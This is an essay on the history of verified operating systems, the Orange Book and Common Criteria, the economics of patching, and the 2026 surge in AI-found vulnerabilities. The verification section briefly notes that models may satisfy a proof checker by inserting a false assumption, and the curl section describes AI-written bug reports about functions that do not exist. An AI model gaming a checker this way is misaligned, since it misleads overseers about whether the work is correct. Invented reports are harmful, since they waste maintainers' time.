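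In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues used more than 12,000 formal specifications to test whether language models could write both a program and a proof that it met its specification. The models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. They solved 44 percent in a version of Rust with similar tools, and 27 percent in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. In Dafny, the success rate on the simpler task of verifying existing programs had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Most of the programs were short exercises, so the results are a poor guide to how models would do on operating systems.

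A test on seL4 itself is more informative. In early 2026 researchers reported that a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, could prove about 52 percent of 660 theorems taken from the seL4 proof. Earlier attempts had reached 27 percent. The model had an advantage over the original team, because somebody had already worked out which theorems to prove and in what order. Most of the original team's work had been finding the right invariants. Still, models have improved at formal proof so quickly that all these figures probably understate what the best ones can do now.

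Better tools are reducing the work of proof even without AI. The seL4 team needed more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. Atmosphere, a verified kernel written in Rust and published in 2025, needed a little over three. Rust's compiler already rules out many of the memory errors that the seL4 team had to rule out by hand, and an automatic solver proves the routine steps. But users have to trust a larger and more complicated checker than the one in Isabelle, the tool used for seL4.

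AI can also attack verified programs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original. Kiran Gopinathan, a programming languages researcher, then used AI to help set up more than 100 million random tests of the new library. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a way to crash the part that opens archive files, which had no proof, and a buffer overflow in the software that runs every Lean program.

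The specification is now the hardest part to get right. In Verina, another benchmark from 2025, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half of 189 small tasks. A checker can't catch a bad specification, because a specification can only be judged against what people want. Models may also satisfy a checker without proving the code correct, for example by adding a false assumption from which anything follows, so researchers have to look for this before they count a success. Demand for proofs is still growing. Industry and government experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked formal verification ninth in importance among ways to improve AI security.

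### Did the 1970s research lead to any of this?

The case for the early researchers rests mostly on their ideas. Klein and colleagues say their approach mirrors UCLA's, since both used refinement and set out to prove that the whole kernel does what its specification says. The PSOS project produced noninterference, which the seL4 team later proved, and much of the thinking behind LOCK. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed that a kernel should only keep programs apart, as if each had its own computer, and leave security policy to the programs. This made the kernel simpler to verify. The kernel on Boeing's helicopter and Amazon's isolation program both do roughly this job.

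Most of the tools came from outside computer security research. Isabelle began at Cambridge in 1986 and descends from a prover that Robin Milner developed at Stanford and Edinburgh in the 1970s for reasoning about programs in general. Leroy wrote CompCert's proof in Coq, a French prover rooted in mathematical logic. seL4 belongs to a family of kernels that began in Germany, where Jochen Liedtke wanted to show that small kernels could be fast. The UCLA group did not invent refinement either, since Milner and Tony Hoare had published its main ideas by 1972.

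American security money did support some provers that lasted. SRI's tools led to PVS, which engineers still use, and Boyer and Moore's prover led to ACL2, which the chip maker AMD used in the 1990s to check division in its processors. But Boyer and Moore had started their prover in Edinburgh, before the military took an interest. Military support could also hinder the work. Once the Defense Department's security centre endorsed a tool, the government restricted the tool's export, and its developers had to convert it to run on Multics just as everyone else was moving to smaller machines. Walker complained to MacKenzie and Pottinger that this used up everybody's energy without advancing the technology.

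The early projects contributed to the later success but probably weren't necessary for it. People in Europe were building provers for other reasons, computers were getting thousands of times faster, and someone would very likely have tried to verify a kernel eventually. The security researchers made it more obvious that a kernel was the thing to verify, and they worked out what it would mean for a kernel to keep data secret. That was a respectable result, but it did nothing for the people who needed secure computers in 1980, because code proof arrived about thirty years too late for them.

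Some of the same people were still working on the problem when the technology became good enough. *Capabilities Revisited* (Neumann and Watson, 2010) announced a new project to build computers around capabilities, 37 years after Neumann's team had begun designing PSOS. The project produced CHERI, a set of processor extensions that check every use of a memory address, and the chip designer Arm built a prototype processor with them. In 2021 researchers at Cambridge and Edinburgh completed a machine-checked proof that programs on Arm's design can't forge a capability, one of the properties that the PSOS team had wanted to prove about its own hardware.

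## Why did the Orange Book not produce secure systems?

By the late 1970s the Defense Department had paid contractors to work on several secure operating systems, but it still could not buy one off the shelf. Its special-purpose computers were also getting harder to maintain because manufacturers kept discontinuing the hardware. Stephen Walker, who oversaw the department's computer security policy, decided to rely on commercial products instead. The government would publish a security rating scale, test the operating systems companies already sold, and list the results for buyers. Murdoch's *How Certification Systems Fail* traces this procedure to the certification process that the Ware report proposed in 1970.

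Walker wanted a civilian agency to do the testing, because the NSA was used to telling companies exactly what to build. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, when he explained this to the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, Inman pounded his desk and said he would go to the president to stop it. The testing centre opened inside the NSA in 1981, with Schell as its deputy director, and published the Orange Book in August 1983.

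### From D to A1

The Orange Book had seven classes. The table below draws on the summary in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991), the examples in the first draft of 1982, and the evaluations that Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998.

| Class | Main requirements | Example in the 1982 draft | Ratings, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None (for systems that fail the other classes) | – | not listed |
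| C1 | Users can protect their files from each other | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and an audit log, a record of who did what | IBM's RACF | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data, and mandatory access control | a modified GCOS | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory control over the whole system, a formal security model, a search for covert channels | Multics, as used at the Pentagon | 6 |
| B3 | A full reference monitor | the Multics that Project Guardian never finished | 5 |
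| A1 | The same features as B3, plus a design proof | SCOMP | 4 |

A higher Orange Book class let a buyer mix more levels of secrecy on one machine. A B3 system could hold Confidential, Secret and Top Secret data together, according to *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering.

Some researchers had wanted separate lists of features and evidence, from which each company would choose the requirements its product would be tested against. Schell argued that purchasing officers didn't know how to compare security designs, so they needed a short scale on which a higher rating was always better. Schaefer, the centre's chief scientist at the time, recalls that this argument settled the dispute.

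The drafters expected a company to get its existing product rated C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then start on the systems that the armed forces really wanted, at B2 and above. The centre's staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They assumed that customers would want these controls, so companies would hurry to provide them.

The drafters expected mandatory controls to be everywhere soon, and a late change to the draft shows how firmly they believed it. Early versions of B1 required labels but did not stop a program from copying secrets into a less secret file. The final version prevented this, because the drafters didn't want programmers to have to write software one way for B1 and another way for B2.

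By the end of 1990 the centre had completed only 20 evaluations, 12 of them at C2. Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or above. Evaluations later became more frequent, with 28 in 1994 and 1995, but 60 of the 76 ratings in Lipner's table are for C2 or B1. These totals overstate the number of products evaluated, because they count some products again each time a new version passed.

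### What counts as an object?

RACF, which added access controls to IBM's mainframes, was the draft's example of a C2 product. In 1984 the centre gave it a C1 rating, the only one it ever awarded. Lipner recalls people saying that RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that ensuring this would slow the system down too much, although ACF2, a competing product, did so and got its C2 at about the same time. Lipner thinks IBM should have seen this problem coming, since the requirement was clear from the text. Schaefer gives a different reason for the rating, that RACF let customers turn off the audit log to improve performance, and both explanations may be true.

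Other requirements were much less clear. C2 called for access controls on "named objects", such as files and programs. Companies and evaluators argued over whether a channel that two programs use to exchange messages is a named object, and whether the rules for logins and audits apply to an operator standing next to the machine. The Orange Book's writers had worked together for years and thought its meaning was obvious, but they often disagreed when evaluators asked them what particular words meant.

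The centre decided to treat each answer as a precedent. An interpretation went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision that could take from weeks to years, while the company waited to find out how to design its product. Schaefer says that interpretations always seemed to add requirements, a trend that became known as "criteria creep". A 1988 entry in an online forum that the centre set up for these arguments defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

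Some of the evaluators' decisions made little practical sense. One company's system included a computer used only for administration, which allowed no outside users or untrusted programs. The evaluators still required that computer to isolate its security software from untrusted programs.

Evaluators also wanted more paperwork than the book seemed to require. The book required user and administrator guides, test records and a modest description of the design for C2 and B1. By the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents, because they said they could not understand the systems without them. That was probably true, since companies' own documents were often incomplete or out of date. But companies responded by hiring people to write descriptions of finished products for the evaluators, and the companies' programmers did not use those descriptions.

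An evaluation could take two or three years. By the end, the company was usually selling a version several updates newer than the one the centre had approved. The centre later let companies update C2 and B1 products without repeating the evaluation, but during Schaefer's time there nobody could agree on how to do this for B2 and above. Some companies gave up during an evaluation because their hardware had become obsolete.

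The evaluators were difficult partly because the centre had hired many of them straight from university, legal rules limited the advice they could give, and they had to treat competing companies alike under a vague text. Senior staff knew that parts of the text were wrong, but the centre's management refused to change it after August 1983 because reopening the wording might have delayed its adoption as a Defense Department standard. The department still did not adopt it until December 1985.

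### Features and assurance on one scale

Each Orange Book class required both a set of features and a level of assurance, meaning evidence that the features work. The classes that required strong evidence also required many features, so a company could not get credit for a simple product with very strong evidence behind it.

The draft Orange Book gave KVM, a secure version of an IBM operating system, as an example of an A1 system. KVM gave each group of users a virtual machine, a simulated computer of their own, and its kernel kept the virtual machines apart. Schaefer says KVM met all the structural and proof requirements for A1. But its kernel could not identify which person inside a shared virtual machine was opening a file, so it failed the rules on individual users at C1 and C2. If the centre had applied the book strictly, it would have given KVM a D.

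The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) found that the scale also discouraged companies from building anything it didn't mention. A product designed around Clark and Wilson's rules for honest bookkeeping would have earned no credit for them. The centre replied that integrity was still a research topic, because nobody had a formal model of it. The council pointed out that the Orange Book did not require a formal model below B2, and that most rated systems in commercial use were below that level.

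Networks were a bigger omission. As of the council's report, the centre had not included network software in any computer's evaluation, although customers would connect many of these machines to networks. Connecting a machine formally cancelled its rating and added unevaluated software that could undermine the rest.

Schaefer still thinks a single scale was right, because ordinary buyers cannot judge a custom list of features. The council thought a simple rating misled those buyers into thinking they could solve a security problem by choosing a product with the right letter grade. Both views had merit, but the drafters could have rated features and assurance separately, each on a short scale. KVM could then have received a high grade for assurance and a low one for its controls on individual users.

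### SCOMP, Blacker and the VAX kernel

Honeywell's SCOMP, which began as part of Project Guardian, received the first A1 rating in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never recovered its costs. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would bring at most 5 percent more customers than a B3, so Honeywell stopped doing formal proofs and aimed for B3.

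The System Development Corporation started work in 1984 on Blacker, a set of devices to protect a Defense Department network. A split between mathematicians and programmers had spoiled the company's proofs on Autodin II, so this time it taught the programmers the mathematical notation and had the mathematicians check the design documents and the code. It wrote and proved each specification an average of about three times before it was satisfied. Blacker received an A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Few companies could have waited that long for their first sale, but the Defense Department sponsored Blacker.

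Digital Equipment Corporation had no such sponsor for the VAX security kernel, the project that produced fuzzy time. It conceived the kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but customers did not begin full trials until late 1989. The trials went well and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, was the manager who made the decision. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling it was better business than selling a product that lost money, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers.

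By 1990 the kernel ran on a model of VAX that was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also designed for time-sharing, when much of the industry had moved to single-user workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but did not expect to earn back the cost.

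Export controls reduced the market further. The State Department restricted sales of B3 and A1 operating systems abroad, and Lipner expected this to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies. The government did not want adversaries to study these systems or use them to keep American intelligence agencies out. That worry was reasonable, but the restrictions discouraged companies from seeking the Orange Book's highest ratings. The big American manufacturers earned a large part of their revenue abroad, and a company that earned one of those ratings could lose its foreign customers.

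MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products took so long to build and evaluate that they were expensive and outdated. Few people bought them, which made each one even more expensive. Slow evaluation was only part of the problem. SCOMP sold badly even after passing its evaluation. Digital abandoned its kernel before it was rated, and most of the delay came from development.

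### Who would buy it?

The Anderson panel had planned in 1972 for a different kind of market. It assumed that the government would buy secure computers the way it usually bought military technology, by requesting bids once the research was finished and having capable suppliers build them. Lipner finds the panel's report "surprisingly silent" about companies that design products for everyone and treat the government as one customer among many.

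This was easier to believe in 1972, when the armed forces were the most important customer for computers. The panel noticed that the market was changing, and predicted that the main part of a computer would soon be "effectively 'free'", so that each user could have one. It added that people would still need secure systems because they would share data and programs over networks. That was a good prediction, but by the time the first A1 systems were ready, customers were buying cheap computers without the security.

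Walker's strategy treated companies as independent sellers, but it depended on demand from outside the armed forces. Businesses had no clearances or classified files for mandatory controls to protect. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix for personal computers, but gave it to Walker's consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

The government was also an unreliable customer. Agencies asked for strong security when they invited bids, then weakened or waived the requirement. After Multics received its B2 rating, a purchasing officer refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system, on the grounds that only one product qualified and the request was therefore anticompetitive. Other agencies demanded an A1 system when a B1 would have been enough, and at least one asked for A2, a class that did not exist. Schaefer could not persuade most of the centre's own office chiefs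 to use a product from its list.

### C2 by '92

In 1987 the government adopted a policy that agencies handling national security information should use C2 systems, and the centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy turned C2 from the level where companies started into the goal.

The policy succeeded in getting products rated. Most large vendors had their ordinary operating systems evaluated at C2, and government buyers soon found it hard to buy one that had not been evaluated. But C2 did not include mandatory access controls, the main defence against Trojan horses.

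The rating could also mean less than buyers supposed. Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating, but as of summer 1996 it applied only to a machine with no network connection and a disabled floppy disk drive. Hardly anyone wanted to use an office computer that way. In the late 1990s, more people made a business of finding flaws in commercial software, and Lipner says that evaluated products withstood this scrutiny no better than unevaluated ones.

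C2 did help make some useful features standard. Today's general-purpose operating systems have individual accounts, let users control who may open their files, and can keep an audit log, which doesn't prevent a break-in but helps investigators afterward. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added these features anyway. They probably would have added much of it, since businesses wanted passwords and file permissions too. But Windows NT is good evidence of the Orange Book's influence. Microsoft designed it to meet C2, with detailed lists of who may use each file, and current versions of Windows still have those lists.

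### The Common Criteria

The American centre evaluated only American companies' products. Other countries set up their own schemes, so companies that sold internationally might have to pass more than one evaluation. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom agreed on joint criteria that rated features and assurance separately. In the late 1990s the United States and its allies replaced the national criteria with the Common Criteria, which mostly followed the European approach.

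Under the Common Criteria, a document called a protection profile lists what a type of product, such as a firewall or a smartcard, should do. An evaluator then checks a product against it. The traditional levels of assurance run from EAL1, which requires only testing of the product's functions, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. Ross Anderson counted 1,472 certified products in 2020, of which 85 were at EAL6 or above.

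The company that makes a product usually pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate it. *Assurance and Sustainability* says that companies shopped around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions or charge the least. They also wrote protection profiles around what their products could already do. A company might submit its boot code for evaluation but leave out most of the operating system. Japanese companies got certificates for ordinary fax machines that did not encrypt faxes.

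The Orange Book had imposed requirements on everyone that suited few, and the Common Criteria overcorrected. Evaluation was still slow and expensive. A new company selling specialised encryption hardware could expect to spend several years and several million euros on it. The criteria did not cover re-evaluation after a change, so they suited smartcards better than software that needs monthly security updates.

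In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the kind the Orange Book was written for, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. According to Lipner, who reports the announcement, evaluators would instead run narrowly defined tests of particular features. The scheme issued a heavily revised profile for operating systems the following year, and NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) lists four updates since then.

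### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Companies still seek certificates, mainly because governments and banks require them. *Common criteria certificates*, a list from the testing laboratory atsec, shows that RACF, which failed to get a C2 rating in 1984, was certified at EAL5+ in September 2022. Apple's iOS 15 received a certificate in November 2022, about two months after Apple released iOS 16.

In February 2025 the European Union began to replace its members' national schemes with a common one, the EUCC. It uses the Common Criteria and has two levels, "substantial" and "high". Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. Companies with a certificate must keep watching for flaws in the product and deal with any they find, so the EUCC puts more emphasis on what happens after an evaluation than the Orange Book did.

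The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies much more widely, to most hardware and software that can connect to a network. From September 2026, it requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of its other rules are due to apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. Most will be able to assess their own products, and makers of operating systems can do so if they follow approved European standards. Much of the law is about repairing products already on sale, an approach the Anderson panel had thought could never make a system secure.

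## Was finding and patching flaws as futile as they said?

The Anderson panel called patching "futile for achieving multilevel security" because every tiger team it knew of had succeeded, and because fixing the flaws a team found left an unknown number of others. A team's results also depend on its members' skill, so if they find nothing, Anderson wrote, "the security state of the system is unknown".

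In one example, after a tiger team broke into a large system, the owner and the manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to it. A new attack then succeeded in less than one person-week. The defenders had done at least 500 times as much work as the attackers.

The panel also estimated what different approaches would cost for one type of system:

| Approach | Cost to the defender | Cost of breaking in afterwards |
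|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | nothing | under $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite everything | $10 million | "blocked" |

These figures are rough, and the panel was arguing for the option in the last row. But they suggest that repairs are a poor choice even if the only goal is to make attacks expensive. Selective rewriting would cost three to five times as much as repairs but add roughly 20 to 50 times as much to the attacker's costs. The panel did not call selective rewriting futile, and recommended studying whether it was feasible.

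### Two catalogues of flaws

ARPA was already paying for a more methodical search for flaws through two projects, Research in Secured Operating Systems (RISOS) at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory and Protection Analysis at the University of Southern California. In 1972 Anderson thought it was too early to judge this work.

RISOS studied three operating systems, from IBM, Univac and the research company BBN, and published its results in 1976. It sorted their flaws into seven classes:

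- The system doesn't fully check what a user's program gives it, such as a memory address.
- Two parts of the system check the same thing by different rules.
- Secrets leak through storage that programs share or reuse.
- Something changes between the moment the system checks it and the moment the system uses it.
- The system doesn't properly establish who a user is or what a program may do.
- The system has a limit but doesn't enforce it, as in a buffer overflow.
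- The program's logic is wrong in some other way that an attacker can use.

The fourth class is the least obvious. Suppose a program asks to open a file that its user is allowed to read. The system checks the file's name and approves the request. Before the system opens the file, the program swaps in the name of a secret file, and the system opens that instead.

Protection Analysis tried to make finding flaws less dependent on talented people. Its researchers reduced known flaws to general patterns, then looked for the same patterns elsewhere. According to the project's 1978 abstract, which UC Davis reprints, they searched Multics for one class of flaw this way and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. They hoped to improve the systems in use over the following ten years, but tools that automatically search code for security flaws became common only in the 2000s.

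The researchers of the 1970s described well the mistakes that programmers would keep making, but knowing these classes of flaw did not stop programmers from making them. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined flaws in the web browser Firefox and in OpenBSD, a free version of Unix whose developers put security first. Buffer overflows were among the most common types in both. Unchecked input and the gap between check and use, now called a race condition, also appeared in both.

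### Why the industry patched anyway

A patch reaches customers who already own the product and costs the manufacturer far less than a redesign. After the Morris worm of 1988, the Defense Department set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports of flaws and coordinate the response. Mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993, published details of flaws, partly to embarrass companies into fixing them. In 1999 MITRE started giving each publicly known flaw a number, called a CVE. Microsoft moved to monthly patches in 2003 so that administrators could plan for them.

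Microsoft had also changed how it wrote software. Worms had spread through its products in 2001, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and search the code for flaws. Steve Lipner, who had sat on the Anderson panel and later cancelled Digital's security kernel, led the effort to make this a permanent process. Programmers had to work out how an attacker might reach each part of a product, avoid functions that copy text without checking its length, and check their code with automatic tools. A security team reviewed the product before release and planned for the flaws that everyone expected to remain.

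Microsoft counted 24 serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in a period after its release, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over the same length of time. Some of the improvement came from switching off features that few customers used. Much of Microsoft's process aimed to keep flaws out of the product rather than patch them later, but it did not include the complete redesign or the proofs that the panel had wanted.

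Random testing, or fuzzing, began in 1988, when a thunderstorm caused noise on the telephone line connecting Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to a Unix machine. The noise changed some of the characters he typed, and programs crashed. He and his students then fed random characters to about 90 Unix programs. On each version of Unix they tested, between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or froze. Dennis Ritchie's similar test at Bell Labs had led to nothing, but Miller's started a field. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and change it further, so they get deeper into the program than they would by pure chance. By 2025, Google's free fuzzing service had helped find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software.

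Companies also began paying outsiders to report flaws. Netscape offered the first well-known bug bounty in 1995, and most large software companies later followed. In 2016 the Defense Department offered one for some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people signed up, and they found 138 valid flaws at a total cost of about $150,000. The department had heard throughout the 1970s that such exercises proved nothing. This one didn't prove that the websites were secure, but it let the department remove those flaws cheaply.

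### Does the supply of flaws run out?

If a program has a fixed number of flaws, each repair leaves fewer for attackers to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence that this was happening by counting the flaws reported in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, as each aged. None showed a clear decline. When he pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, in a way that he knew would exaggerate any decline, he still estimated that flaws had a half-life of roughly three years.

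He also pointed out that announcing a flaw has a cost. Attackers learn about it too, and they can use it on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw independently. Let *C*(private) be the damage while only a few attackers know about it, and *C*(public) the damage after everyone does. Someone who finds a flaw reduces the expected damage by announcing it only if

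*p* × (*C*(private) + *C*(public)) > *C*(public).

If the private damage is $2 million and the public damage is $10 million, *p* has to be above 83 percent. Rescorla thought *p* was usually tiny, because a large program has so many flaws that two people will seldom find the same one. He concluded that the effort might be better spent on recovering from attacks and getting people to install patches. He exempted research on new kinds of flaws and on finding flaws automatically.

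His data were poor, as he acknowledged. The database often didn't give the version in which a flaw first appeared, and he had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter tried to do better in *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD because if its developers couldn't reduce the supply of flaws, probably nobody could. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, and went through old versions of the source code by hand to find when each flaw had first appeared.

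Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the version from May 1998. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. (These add up to 86, not 87.) A statistical model estimated that people had found about 68 percent of the old flaws by the end, which would leave around 40. But the decline was slow. Finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years, even though the system's developers were unusually keen to find them.

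Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure effort either, so people may have lost interest in the old code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and the web server Tomcat, the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell with the number of fixes. A year with few fixes may mean that fewer people were working on the problem.

The longer study by Shi and colleagues found 263 flaws in OpenBSD between 1998 and 2020, and the number per line of code mostly fell. Firefox also improved between 2011 and 2020. But new code was not reliably safer than old code in either project. Recent versions look better than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws.

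### A stock that drains and refills

A small model shows how old flaws can run out while the program as a whole never becomes free of them. Suppose a program has *S* undiscovered flaws and new code adds *n* more each year. Developers find and fix flaws at a rate *f*, so that a flaw lasts 1/*f* years on average. Then

yearly change in *S* = *n* − *fS*.

If nobody adds new code, *n* is zero and the flaws slowly disappear, like the old ones in OpenBSD. Otherwise the number of flaws settles at *S* = *n*/*f*, where developers fix flaws as fast as new ones arrive. If *n* is 100 new flaws a year and *f* is 0.2, so that a flaw lasts five years on average, a program that starts with 1,000 flaws will still have about 570 after ten years and will never have fewer than 500.

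Once the number of unfixed flaws has settled, developers fix 100 a year because 100 new ones arrive. If they were ten times better at finding flaws, they would still fix 100 a year, but 50 would remain unfixed instead of 500. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that counts of repaired bugs mislead because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. In the model, a steady count is also misleading because it measures how fast flaws arrive, not how many are left.

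Now suppose that a new tool raises *f* from 0.2 to 2, so that a flaw lasts six months on average:

| Year | Flaws found and fixed | Flaws left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 500 |
| 1 | 489 | 111 |
| 2 | 153 | 58 |
| 3 | 107 | 51 |

The number of fixes jumps and then returns almost to where it began, but the program now has about a tenth as many flaws.

Attackers can use the tool too. If they search one percent as hard as the developers, they find about five flaws in the first year with it, up from about one a year before. After that they go back to about one a year, because the tool is better but fewer flaws remain. Each flaw used to last about five years before the developers fixed it, so the attackers had about five at any time. Now each lasts about six months, and more often than not the attackers have none. Patching could therefore do a lot of good even if it never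 eliminated the last flaw.

In this greatly simplified model, all flaws are equally easy to find and equally useful, developers repair a flaw as soon as they find it, repairs work, and customers install them immediately. But in a large sample of open-source security patches from before 2018, about 7 percent did not completely close the hole, and nearly 5 percent caused other problems.

### A hundred thousand flaws

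In 2026 AI systems became good enough at reading code to find flaws in large numbers. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of what the firm was seeing to searches with AI. Microsoft had averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post by Cisco's security research group, Talos. Microsoft issued 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

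This looks like the first year in the table. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. The model predicts the same if new flaws keep arriving at the old rate, but they may arrive faster because programmers are also using AI to write code much faster. If programmers add ten times as many flaws, the stock returns to 500 even with the tenfold improvement in finding them.

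Attackers exploit very few of the flaws that people find. Microsoft announced 1,415 flaws in October, of which attackers had already exploited one. VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of all flaws and that this share has stayed stable. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar figure for the flaws that AI had found by July. Even with a stable share, attackers still exploit twice as many flaws if the total doubles.

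Other counts show a smaller increase. The US government's list of exploited flaws grew 37 percent faster than a year earlier, while the number of published flaws rose 105 percent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already have patches, and think AI may be helping attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Rescorla had worried that disclosure would help attackers in this way, and AI seems to be making the problem worse.

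### Finding is faster than fixing

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that has billions of installations. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how people hoping for a bounty sent him confident AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. He ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. The reports then got much better, and he now has many good ones. Many describe real bugs that are not security problems, and few include a fix. Working out whether a report matters takes hours to days, although the fix is usually quick.

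Other maintainers probably face the same problem, because the reports come from so many sources. VulnCheck credits Anthropic, whose Glasswing programme looks for flaws in widely used software, with 442 CVEs by 9 November. Cornelißen puts that at about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Many other researchers and companies also search code with AI tools. If maintainers can't keep up, a better search tool mainly produces a list of unpatched flaws, and attackers with similar tools can find many of the same ones.

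Stenberg already gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools on the same code. This undermines Rescorla's argument for leaving flaws alone, which relied on *p*, the chance that someone else would find the same flaw, being tiny. If an attacker with an ordinary AI system is likely to find a flaw within months, keeping it secret won't protect anyone for long. The case for finding and fixing flaws is therefore stronger than it was in 2004, even though announcing them has become more dangerous.

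### Does cheap discovery help the panel's case?

The surge in flaws found in 2026 supports the panel's claim that repairs leave many flaws behind. Microsoft had spent more than twenty years on training, fuzzing, bounties and monthly patches, yet AI systems still found enough flaws in its products to make an advisory list fourteen times the usual length. Nobody had known how many flaws were left, and the panel had warned against taking a falling count of flaws found as proof that a product was nearly clean.

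But the panel also assumed that searching for flaws would remain slow, unsystematic work for a few experts. It expected an attacker to need at most three months to find a new hole in a repaired system, and it had no reason to expect that defenders could search the whole system first. A company can now run an AI search on every change before releasing it. In the model, this lowers *n* as well as raising *f*, and the two improvements multiply. If a company removes half of the new flaws before release and finds the rest ten times faster, it has 25 flaws instead of 500. This will be much harder for small projects with a single maintainer than for Microsoft.

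An AI search that finds no flaws doesn't show that a system is secure, and neither does a tiger team's failure to break in. A better model may find a flaw next month. The Air Force wanted to give accounts to people who might be spies, so it was right to want a proof. Most other organisations would gain a lot if attackers usually had no unpatched flaw to use, though the organisations would have to install the patches.

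If the monthly counts fall in 2027 while people keep searching just as hard, the old flaws are probably running out. If the counts stay at 10,000 or more, programmers are probably adding flaws about as fast as AI can find them.

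## What have major breaches turned on, and what early work addressed it?

Software flaws are now the most common way into an organisation's computers, but about two-thirds of known break-ins start some other way. The two best-known annual surveys both show this, although they draw on different cases.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, over about a year up to autumn 2025. Its cases come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. *M-Trends 2026* covers only attacks investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, so its sample probably leans towards skilled attackers and victims who could pay for expert help.

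| How attackers first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen passwords and other login details | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing (a fake message) | 16% | 6%, email only |
| An invented story, often told by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Access that another attacker already had | not listed | 10% |

Until the 2026 edition, stolen login details had always led Verizon's table, which covers only the first step of each attack. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) cautions that part of their fall comes from counting attacks that use invented stories separately. Passwork, which has a commercial interest because it sells password software, says that Verizon found misused login details at some point in 39 percent of breaches.

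The flaws that attackers exploit are often simple. The three that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all in business software that companies had connected to the internet. One let strangers upload files to SAP servers without logging in, and another let them run their own code on Oracle servers. The RISOS project had listed this kind of mistake, failing to establish who is making a request, in 1976.

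### Seven large cases

The seven cases below show how one mistake leads to the next, which percentages don't. They were chosen from the largest breaches since 1988 for how much investigators have made public about them. Most of the victims are American. SolarWinds also met these criteria but is left out because it began with planted code.

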